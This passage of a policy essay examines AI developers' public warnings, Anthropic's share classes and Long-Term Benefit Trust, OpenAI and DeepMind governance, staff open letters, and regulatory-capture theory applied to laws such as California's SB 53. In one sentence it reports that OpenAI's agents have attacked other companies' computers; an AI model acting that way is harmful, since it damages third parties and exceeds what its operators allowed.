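Amodei repeated the forecast in January 2026, then softened it in May without withdrawing it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, describes him on stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, talking about the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because coal power became cheaper and people used more of it. Similarly, if AI makes lawyers ten times as productive, the number of lawyers holds steady as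 long as clients buy ten times as much legal work. But in the same conversation, Amodei also warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause a "big disruption".

Later that month, Altman went further and said he was "delighted to be wrong" about the loss of entry-level jobs, according to *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies* (Rogelberg, 2026). He still defended speaking up, because he had seen a real risk and thought people should discuss it.

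Critics noticed that both companies were preparing to sell shares. In the Wall Street Journal article *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario* (Bindley, 2026), the economist David Autor offers two possible explanations for the shift. The executives may have noticed that the labour market wasn't imploding, or realised that it was "simply bad business" to say their product would destroy the economy. There was also political pressure. Fortune (2026) reports that the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Amodei "an ideological lunatic" at a congressional hearing in April, during a wider quarrel between Anthropic and the government.

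Altman's change of tone fits both of Autor's explanations. The commercial one fits Amodei less well, because his more optimistic message lasted about a month. In June, in the essay where he called for binding law, he wrote that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". In September, weeks before it filed to sell shares, Anthropic published three scenarios for the American job market. One press headline about them was *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026). Amodei may simply be gentler when speaking beside a banker than when writing for policymakers.

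The evidence so far doesn't favour the original forecast. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that unemployment was 4.2 percent in June and had not risen faster among workers whose tasks Claude often automates. But hiring of young workers in exposed occupations had softened, and the forecast runs until May 2030, so it could still come true. Anthropic deserves some credit for the fact that its economist could publicly contradict its chief executive, though the company also gets to sound alarming to legislators and reassuring to customers.

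Whether Amodei was right to warn is a separate question from whether his forecast was right. If a harm has probability *p*, preparation would save *S*, and the alarm does damage *C*, then warning is worthwhile when *pS* > *C*. A 10 percent chance of mass unemployment would justify a fairly damaging alarm, even though the person who raised it would look foolish nine times out of ten. But Amodei said only that this "could" happen, and without a probability it is hard to hold him accountable for the forecast. A legislator deciding how much to spend on retraining needs to know whether he meant 10 percent or 60.

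A deeper problem is that premise 1 barely applies to jobs. Anthropic learns before outsiders do that a model can draft a contract, but it has no special knowledge of whether law firms will then dismiss their junior staff. According to Bindley, Altman admitted that predictions about the technology had been about right, while those about its social and economic effects had been "pretty wrong". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) gives an example from early 2025, when Amodei predicted that AI would write up to 90 percent of software code within six to nine months. This was largely true at Anthropic, but at most other businesses the share was about 20 to 40 percent.

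Economists, who are well placed to judge such forecasts, disagree about them. The Carnegie Endowment sorts participants in the debate by when they expect AI to do many work tasks reliably and how quickly they expect new jobs to appear. It puts Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek among the alarmed, and the Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu among the patient. The duty-to-warn argument is therefore stronger for dangers that follow directly from what a model can do, such as breaking into computers, than for those that depend on how millions of employers respond.

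### If it is so dangerous, why build it?

Amodei answers the objection that someone who believed a product might endanger the world would presumably not make it, first by pointing to the benefits of AI. His father died in 2006 of a disease whose cure rate rose from 50 to roughly 95 percent within about four years, so he has a personal reason to see delay as harmful. He also argues that stopping would achieve little, because one company that slowed down would not stop the others. In September 2026 he wrote that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

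The argument that "someone else will" is flawed because every developer can make it, and each is the "someone else" in the others' argument. It is also weakest for the leading company. If a developer with a three-month lead drops out, the world reaches the same abilities about three months later, and perhaps later still, because the remaining companies have one fewer rival to keep up with. Karpf rejects the premise altogether, writing that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" and that regulation shapes which uses of a technology are profitable.

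Amodei's own career makes the reply harder to accept, because his attempts to make AI safer have twice added to the race. He helped scale up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, partly to study a method for making models follow human intentions. He then left because he didn't trust the company's leaders, and co-founded another frontier developer.

In November, Amodei admitted that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but argued that Anthropic makes up for it through a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies soon take more interest in that practice. Some outside evidence supports this. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a comparable framework three months later,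 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Still, nobody has measured whether such gains outweigh the effect of an additional strong competitor, and Amodei has a large financial interest in concluding that they do.

Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He hasn't said what would convince him. But in 2025 he did name a condition for slowing down, which was models getting a few years ahead while alignment techniques stayed where they were. He said then that he was warning so that the industry would not have to slow. Fourteen months later he decided that safety work was falling behind and called for a slower pace, so he has at least moved in the direction he said he would.

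None of this bears much on whether the danger is real, since a hypocrite can give an accurate warning. But a developer that warns of a catastrophe is still responsible for its own part in causing one. Similarly, under product law, a manufacturer that could reasonably have made its product safer can't escape liability by putting a warning label on it.

### Do warnings crowd out present harms?

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thinks talk of future catastrophe distracts from the damage AI companies are doing now. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her comments to the BBC, which name environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. She also calls the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". According to Information for Practice's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid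 of them*, the companies reply that they are warning about an inevitable future and that safety matters now and later.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested Bender's claim about attention in three survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about catastrophic risks from AI became more worried about them, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern.

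This is good evidence about the public, but legislators may be different. A committee can hold only so many hearings, and a bill about biological weapons leaves fewer for other subjects. Amodei's June essay partly supports Bender. He treats hostility to data centres as largely "a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties", although he agrees that AI companies should pay for the increases in electricity prices they cause. People who live beside a data centre may well be worried about the data centre itself. The law he proposed would also let the government block models only for four catastrophic dangers, which include none of the harms Bender names.

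However, the distinction between present and future harm is less clear than it was. OpenAI's agents have already attacked other companies' computers, so earlier warnings about that kind of behaviour were not a distraction from real problems. Bender's objection is a good reason to legislate about present harms as well, but it is not a reason for developers to keep quiet about future ones.

### Do warnings make the race worse?

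A warning that AI will be enormously powerful may convince its audience to build it first. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the American bomb programme grew out of the government's response. Warnings about AI have had a similar effect. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent decades warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, had done more than anyone to accelerate its development. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and played an important part in the decision to start OpenAI.

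The effect of a warning depends on what it is about. In the earlier example of two companies, a company earns 12 by going fast while its rival is careful, and 9 if both are careful. Suppose a warning convinces both companies that going fast would cost them 5 more in accidents than they had thought. A company would then earn 7 instead of 12 by going fast against a careful rival, and 1 instead of 6 if both went fast, so each would do better by being careful whatever the other did. Suppose instead the warning convinces them that overtaking a careful rival brings lasting dominance, worth another 8. Going fast against a careful rival would then earn a company 20, so it would gain 11 by going fast instead of 3, and a fine would have to exceed 11 to keep both companies careful.

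Amodei warns that developers could lose control of their models, which is a reason for everyone to slow down. But he also writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Chinese and American officials who believed this would both want to speed up.

The events of September 2026 are some evidence against the most pessimistic version of the objection. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, describes heads of rival companies joining Amodei's call rather than using it as a chance to overtake him. That month the White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Both developments followed the Hugging Face attack, which frightened people as essays had not, so it is hard to say how much the warnings contributed.

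## Owners, directors and staff who want more than profit

A chief executive who feels a duty to warn still answers to a board, which answers to shareholders. American law gives directors considerable freedom to accept lower profits, though many people assume it requires companies to earn as much as they can.

### What directors may do

Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed that a decision served the company. A shareholder who objects must rebut that presumption, usually by showing a conflict of interest or gross carelessness. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs sued because the baseball team was losing money and was the only major league team without lights for night games at home. Its president, Philip Wrigley, thought baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm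 the neighbourhood. An Illinois court refused to interfere, partly because a decaying neighbourhood might eventually hurt the team too.

The directors of an ordinary company could justify holding back a dangerous model by arguing that a disaster would be bad for business. They would face more legal risk if they admitted that shareholders would only lose money by the decision. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence at the classified-advertising site Craigslist because the company's controllers wanted to protect the site's public-spirited culture rather than its value to stockholders.

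Directors also have less freedom when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the platform.

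Directors of a public benefit corporation don't have to justify every sacrifice of profit as good for stockholders. Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But Delaware's statute doesn't specify how much weight to give each. A board could comply whether it gave up $10 billion for safety or nothing, provided that the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a person of sound judgment might approve.

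Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance profit against other interests. They need to own 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million would buy about 24,100 shares. The people whom a careless developer might harm can't sue on this ground, so enforcement depends on investors, who would often profit when directors neglect those other interests.

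A company can also give up its public benefit status. xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped the status by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025. The duty has little precedent in very large companies, since the publicly traded examples Ortutay names, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker, are far smaller than Anthropic.

### Who controls Anthropic

The law permits Anthropic's directors to give up profit, but whether they do depends largely on who can appoint and remove them. The company has five classes of shares, which separate financial rights from voting rights.

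| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together at most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
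| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

Founder control is common in technology. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's version is unusually strong, because a founder could give away 98 percent of their ordinary shares without losing any say over the Class F vote.

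The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic stock. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, and so would keep about $4 billion. The pledge weakens their personal interest in profit without removing it, and a founder who wants to fund good causes also has a reason to want a high share price.

The trust is the other centre of power. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to balance profit and mission properly at "key junctures" whose consequences would reach far beyond Anthropic. The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when the company filed to go public, and the trustees have no financial interest in the trust's share. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security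 think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and none of the four made their name in AI safety.

According to Ortutay, the trust elects only three of the seven directors by itself, although the cover of the share filing describes the directors it elects as a majority of the board. The other stockholders elect three more, which in practice means the founders choose them. The trust nominates the seventh but can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control.

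Suppose the board is deciding whether to delay a profitable model by six months. If the founders favour the delay, outside investors can't outvote them. If the trust favours the delay and the founders oppose it, the trust can install three directors who agree, but it still needs a fourth vote. It can't order any director to vote its way. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing also denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy.

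The founders' protection against impatient outside investors depends on a majority of founders agreeing on how to vote the Class F share. When they can't agree, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If 60 percent of the Class A votes then go to a board candidate who promises faster releases, so do 60 percent of the Class F votes, and the candidate wins.

According to Mowshowitz, the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The trust gains power if enough founders leave, because the Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. But Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the founders can confidentially name ranked successors, so the share may last a long time.

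The trust appears to have lost power when Anthropic listed. Before then, it elected four of the seven directors outright, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In the post, loops also complained that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or a voting agreement that might bind the trustees, so outsiders couldn't tell how independent the trustees were. Investors always had some power over the trust too. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of them could terminate it.

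In the filing, Anthropic doesn't promise to put its mission first whenever it conflicts with returns. Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing down both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. In his account, Anthropic doesn't intend to slow down on its own and tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI, the process Amodei wants a law to slow down. That fits a company caught in a collective action problem, but it is hard to reconcile with an owner who has decided to accept less profit.

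### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled a public benefit corporation that runs the business. The foundation started with about 26 percent of the shares, slightly fewer than Microsoft, but it can appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

OpenAI also accepted conditions from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. When its directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns. On paper this is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance, and public officials can enforce it. But after the reorganisation, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the foundation was largely supervising itself. A critic quoted in Fortune expects OpenAI to ask for looser terms if its structure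 makes it harder to sell shares at a good price.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. Google DeepMind therefore has no trust or foundation of its own and remains part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, can argue for a slower pace, but Alphabet's management can overrule him.

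Alphabet still doesn't have to maximise profit from AI. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, and advertising brings in most of its revenue, so it could absorb the lost revenue from a delayed model more easily than Anthropic could. Voting control lets founders act on their beliefs, but those beliefs differ. Mark Zuckerberg has similar control at Meta and is much less enthusiastic about pacing.

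### Staff who can leave

Relatively few people know how to train a frontier model, and rivals are keen to hire them. Suppose a decision would bring in an extra $500 million, but 30 researchers would quit on principle, each costing the company $20 million in delay and recruitment. The decision would lose $100 million overall, so the researchers' scruples would lead even a manager who cared only about profit to drop it.

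Google's staff showed some influence over the company in 2018, when thousands of them protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage and Google decided not to renew it. In 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time for work that Anthropic had refused on the terms offered.

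But staff don't always push towards caution. In November 2023, the nonprofit board that then controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Many employees stood to lose money because the dispute endangered a planned sale of their shares. The board had the legal power to put the mission first, but couldn't use it when most of the staff were opposed.

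The broadest statement of what staff believe is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July 28 letter in which employees asked for government help with tools for pacing AI development. It warned that once AI automates AI research, AI capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The letter did not ask any company to slow down immediately, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signers he had spoken to didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

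The letter had 1,134 signers on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) reproduces an early count by company, in which 546 people at Anthropic had signed, or 9.8 percent of the workforce, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google, including DeepMind. The percentages are rough because the workforce figures came from LinkedIn.

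These are small minorities, but they include people a developer would struggle to replace, such as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Signing took little courage at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both endorsed the letter, but it probably took more at Meta because Zuckerberg disagreed. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter far too soft. He wrote that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed as widely about whether it would collapse. The letter also contained no threat to resign or stop work, so it put much less pressure on management than OpenAI's employees had in 2023. Geoff Penington, a signer from OpenAI who was presumably still looking for big improvements in training, wrote that he used to wish they were easier to find and now half wished they were harder.

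### Investors and computing contracts

Amodei has been fairly open about the tension between safety and revenue. In a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025, he explained why Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states despite his misgivings about enriching their rulers. He wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under enormous commercial pressure and that its safety work made things harder. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, he said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

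Anthropic's contracts for computing power limit its freedom to forgo revenue more than its charter does. It had $131 billion in hand before the share offering, which together with a private placement raised another $107 billion. The total of $238 billion is less than a third of its roughly $800 billion in commitments, so most of the money has to come from customers or new investors. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, $800 billion is nearly twelve years of revenue. Amodei had told Patel that a developer could go bankrupt if it bought computing power for growth that then arrived a year late. A long pause could cause such a delay, and the founders and the trust have no power to cancel what Anthropic owes its suppliers.

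Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and makes shares less useful for paying researchers, so investors' impatience can affect staff too. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it spends billions of dollars. Investors knew about the founders' control and the public benefit purpose when they bought the shares, which may make them somewhat more patient.

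Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come if public benefit becomes costly. She also doubts that people inside Silicon Valley would know how to measure public benefit. Anthropic's structure lets its leaders accept a loss that an ordinary board might find hard to defend, but a company could have the same charter, trust and founders' share without ever having given up money for safety.

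## Rules that burden rivals more

A developer can have a purely commercial reason to support a rule that raises its own costs. If the rule costs its rivals more, the developer's profits can rise. Critics have often accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting such rules, and economists developed the theory behind this accusation decades before either company existed.

### What an industry can get from the state

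*The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the University of Chicago economist George Stigler, is the usual starting point. Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and that the rules then operate mainly for its benefit. He rejected the idea that governments regulate mainly to protect the public.

A government can force people to do things, which no company can. An industry could use this power to get a subsidy, but newcomers would soon arrive to share the money, so it often does better by using the power to keep them out. Stigler's examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

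Stigler also tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks took business from railroads mainly on short journeys, so railroads had most reason to want low limits where their average haul was short. The limits were lower in those states, and also where fewer farmers owned trucks and where the roads were worse. Together these factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Protecting bad roads from heavy trucks is a good public reason for a limit, so Stigler's evidence is also consistent with motives other than the railroads' profits.

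Economists now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks the phrase is wrong for AI. Capture implies that the regulator started out independent, but in his view big business created these rules and has controlled them from the start.

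Later economists found Stigler's claims too sweeping. An essay in ProMarket, which the Stigler Center publishes, lists overclaiming as the first of his article's weaknesses. His colleague Sam Peltzman still thinks the insight matters but states it less absolutely. The Conversable Economist (2022), a blog by the economist Timothy Taylor, gives two of Peltzman's examples, drug approval and the American banking reforms of 2010. Both may do more good than harm, but they also protect large companies, which can afford the paperwork much more easily than small ones. Many small banks closed or were sold after the reforms.

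### When a costly rule is profitable

Stigler was mostly concerned with whole industries. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows that a single large company gains from a measure that raises costs for every company, including itself, if the measure raises the market price by more than it raises the company's own average cost.

A company that sells *x* units at price *p* and average cost *c* makes a profit of (*p* − *c*)*x*. If a rule changes the price by Δ*p* and the average cost by Δ*c*, and the company still sells *x* units, its profit changes by (Δ*p* − Δ*c*)*x*. Profit therefore rises whenever Δ*p* > Δ*c*, and the company may gain more by adjusting how much it sells.

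The price rises because smaller rivals cut back when each unit costs them more to produce. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, gave a fuller version of the model, which in a simple case reduces to

Δ*p* = *m* × *s* / (*s* + *d*)

Here *m* is the increase in the rivals' cost of producing one more unit, *s* is how much more the rivals would sell if the price rose by a dollar, and *d* is how much less customers would buy. Suppose a rule adds $2 to the rivals' cost and 50 cents to the large company's average cost, with *s* at 3 and *d* at 1. The price rises by $1.50, so the large company gains $1 on every unit. If *d* is 9 instead, because customers can easily do without the product, the price rises by only 50 cents and the large company gains nothing.

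Many of the costs of AI regulation are fixed. A risk report costs about the same to write whether a million people use the model or a hundred million do. A fixed cost adds nothing to the cost of serving one more customer, so it raises prices only if it drives some rivals out of business or discourages new ones from starting.

Suppose complying with a law costs a company $20 million a year, whatever its size. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 4 percent for one with $500 million. If both charge $20 a month for a subscription, the law costs the larger company two cents per monthly payment and the smaller one 80 cents. If the smaller company's profit margin was 3 percent, it now loses money. If it closes, the larger company may well be able to raise its price by more than two cents and keep its customers, which would leave it better off than before the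 law.

Now suppose the law exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less.

| Annual revenue | Burden without the exemption | Burden with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $500 million | 4% | None |

The exemption gives the smallest company an advantage over the largest instead of a disadvantage. The largest pays $20 million a year that the smallest doesn't, and it has no reason to expect a higher price in return. The company with $600 million is worst off because it pays the full amount out of a modest income. A company just below the exemption threshold also has a reason to stay there, unless the extra business that would take it over the threshold would bring in more than $20 million in profit.

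### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company seldom wins such a rule by saying that it wants to hurt its competitors. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how companies get help winning one. Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s. He expected to teach regulators some economics and to find industry on his side, but some companies feared he would succeed in getting rid of the costly rules.

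The title "Bootleggers and Baptists" comes from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they sell illegal alcohol while the legal sellers are shut. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers benefit without having to argue for it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), where he described the bootleggers as chief executives who wanted protection from start-ups and open-source competition.

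In Yandle's example the Baptists and the bootleggers are different people, but an AI company may employ both kinds, so its position on the details of a law is better evidence of its motives than how sincere it sounds. A sincere Baptist would also want the police to arrest bootleggers, while a bootlegger would support the closing hours but oppose the arrests. Similarly, a developer that supports a law only for its effect on rivals would probably resist the parts that restrict its own best models.

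### Two precedents

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the US Food and Drug Administration the power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris, which sold about half of the cigarettes in the country, supported the act, as did health groups such as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The company's main rivals, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the act. Opponents nicknamed it the Marlboro Monopoly Act, after Philip Morris's leading brand.

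The law restricted advertising, which a smaller brand needs more than a famous one does. Cigarettes already on the market in February 2007 could stay there, while new products needed the FDA's permission. But Philip Morris also accepted that the FDA could order changes to its cigarettes, including lower nicotine, and that it would pay the largest share of the agency's fees, which were proportional to market share.

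A more encouraging case is DuPont, which was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. DuPont fought regulation for about a decade, then came out for international limits in 1986, the year before governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. In 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. They brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and it was developing substitutes that cost considerably more, which customers had little reason to buy while CFCs were legal. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), therefore treat DuPont's support as a commercial strategy. The scientific evidence was also getting stronger, so the company had more than one reason to change its mind. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

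DuPont stood to gain from the removal of CFCs, which was the treaty's purpose, while Philip Morris gained partly from a provision protecting cigarettes sold in 2007, which were no safer than newer ones. A provision that helps its corporate supporter but does little for the stated purpose is much better evidence of a bootlegger than a company's gain alone.

### Size thresholds

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation on October 14, 2025, in reply to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports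 that Clark found the attack "perplexing", since the company agreed with the administration in many areas. A week later Amodei published a rebuttal, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

The main state law Anthropic had backed by then was California's SB 53, which Newsom had signed two weeks before. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which very few start-ups do. Start-ups that build a product on another developer's model have no reporting duties under the law, though they might pay slightly higher prices if that developer passed on its costs.

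The heavier duties apply only to covered developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. A breach can cost them up to $1 million, which is 0.005 percent of annual revenue for a company that makes $20 billion a year.

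In a post on X on August 15, 2026, Amodei cited SB 53 to argue that Anthropic tries to slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He overstated the exemption when he wrote that the law "completely" exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. A smaller developer that crosses the computing threshold must still publish a short report on each new model, with details such as its release date and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. But these duties are light, and the law's civil penalties for reporting failures apply only to large developers.

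Amodei also mentioned SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and wrote that Anthropic had objected to its lower threshold. That bill measured size by training cost rather than revenue. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a threshold of $100 million in computing power for training a model, so the bill could have covered a young company with wealthy investors and no revenue.

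Sacks's charge therefore fits SB 53 poorly. The law burdens Anthropic more than it burdens start-ups, and richer rivals such as Google can bear the same burden more easily. The exemption also lasts long enough for a serious competitor to grow. Anthropic, founded in 2021, would have stayed below the revenue line for at least its first three years. Still, the exemption doesn't show that Anthropic was being generous, because California's legislators might have insisted on one whatever Anthropic wanted. Stigler noticed that politics tends to favour small companies within an industry. When the American government handed out quotas for imported oil in 1959, the smallest refineries got 11.4 percent of their daily needs and the largest 3.8 percent.

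*This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes a somewhat different complaint in response to a June 2025 essay in which Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Amodei wanted a national transparency standard, and narrow state laws until there was one. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute replied that the leading state proposals went well beyond transparency and included audits and even criminal penalties.

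Arithmetic supports part of this complaint. If each of the 50 states had its own law and complying with each cost $1 million a year, the total would be 0.25 percent of revenue for the company with $20 billion and 10 percent for the one with $500 million. But this assumes the laws have no exemptions, and a developer can oppose a ban on all state laws without supporting the worst of them. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, whom Reason quotes against Amodei, also favours a national transparency law.

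### Licences and tests before release

Stigler's theory fits licensing best, because nobody can enter the market without a licence. A start-up that spends $10 million a month and waits six months for approval of its first model would spend $60 million with nothing to sell. An established developer waiting for approval of its next model would still earn money from its current one, and would face no new competitors in the meantime. Salop and Scheffman found that even a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can increase an industry's profits if new firms can't enter and customers have few alternatives.

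Altman supported licensing by a new agency when he testified to the Senate in May 2023, and The Dispatch's *The Worst Possible Reason to Support New AI Regulation* described this as one of many cases of established businesses asking for regulation. The Washington Examiner expected OpenAI to have a leading role when officials wrote the rules, and noted that a senator had asked Altman whether he would run the agency. Altman had told the senators that he didn't want to slow down small start-ups or open-source work, and that licences should apply only above some level of capability. Microsoft went further that month, proposing in *Governing AI* that developers should run the most capable models only in licensed data centres. Because Microsoft rents out data centres, this proposal is an unusually clear example of a rule that could benefit the company asking for it.

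Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would also let the government block a model, but it focuses on frontier models. In his August post, Amodei wrote that the testing Anthropic had advocated would be more rigorous for the most advanced models than for those behind them. A company behind the frontier could then release its model with less delay than Anthropic could, which is the opposite of raising rivals' costs. The risk to Anthropic is also real, since the government had already cut off foreign customers' access to Fable for a time in June.

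A small company loses its protection from the rules when it catches up with the leaders. It would then face the full tests for the first time, while its competitors would have been through them repeatedly and perhaps helped design them. The charge of regulatory capture is weak against a law that tests only frontier models by published standards, but fairly strong against a general licence that an official can withhold for vague reasons.

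### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with enough computing power can download the model and run it. A free model limits what Anthropic or OpenAI can charge for a similar one. Stigler would have expected both companies to object to open-weight models, since he thought industries use the state against substitutes, as butter producers did against margarine.

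Senator Chris Murphy reacted with alarm after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that used its AI. In November 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," according to Fortune (2025). He thought Anthropic was frightening legislators into restricting open models. Nvidia had said much the same that August, in a statement about "regulatory capture against open source". Both companies had a commercial interest in open models, because Meta had released some and Nvidia sells chips to the people who run them.

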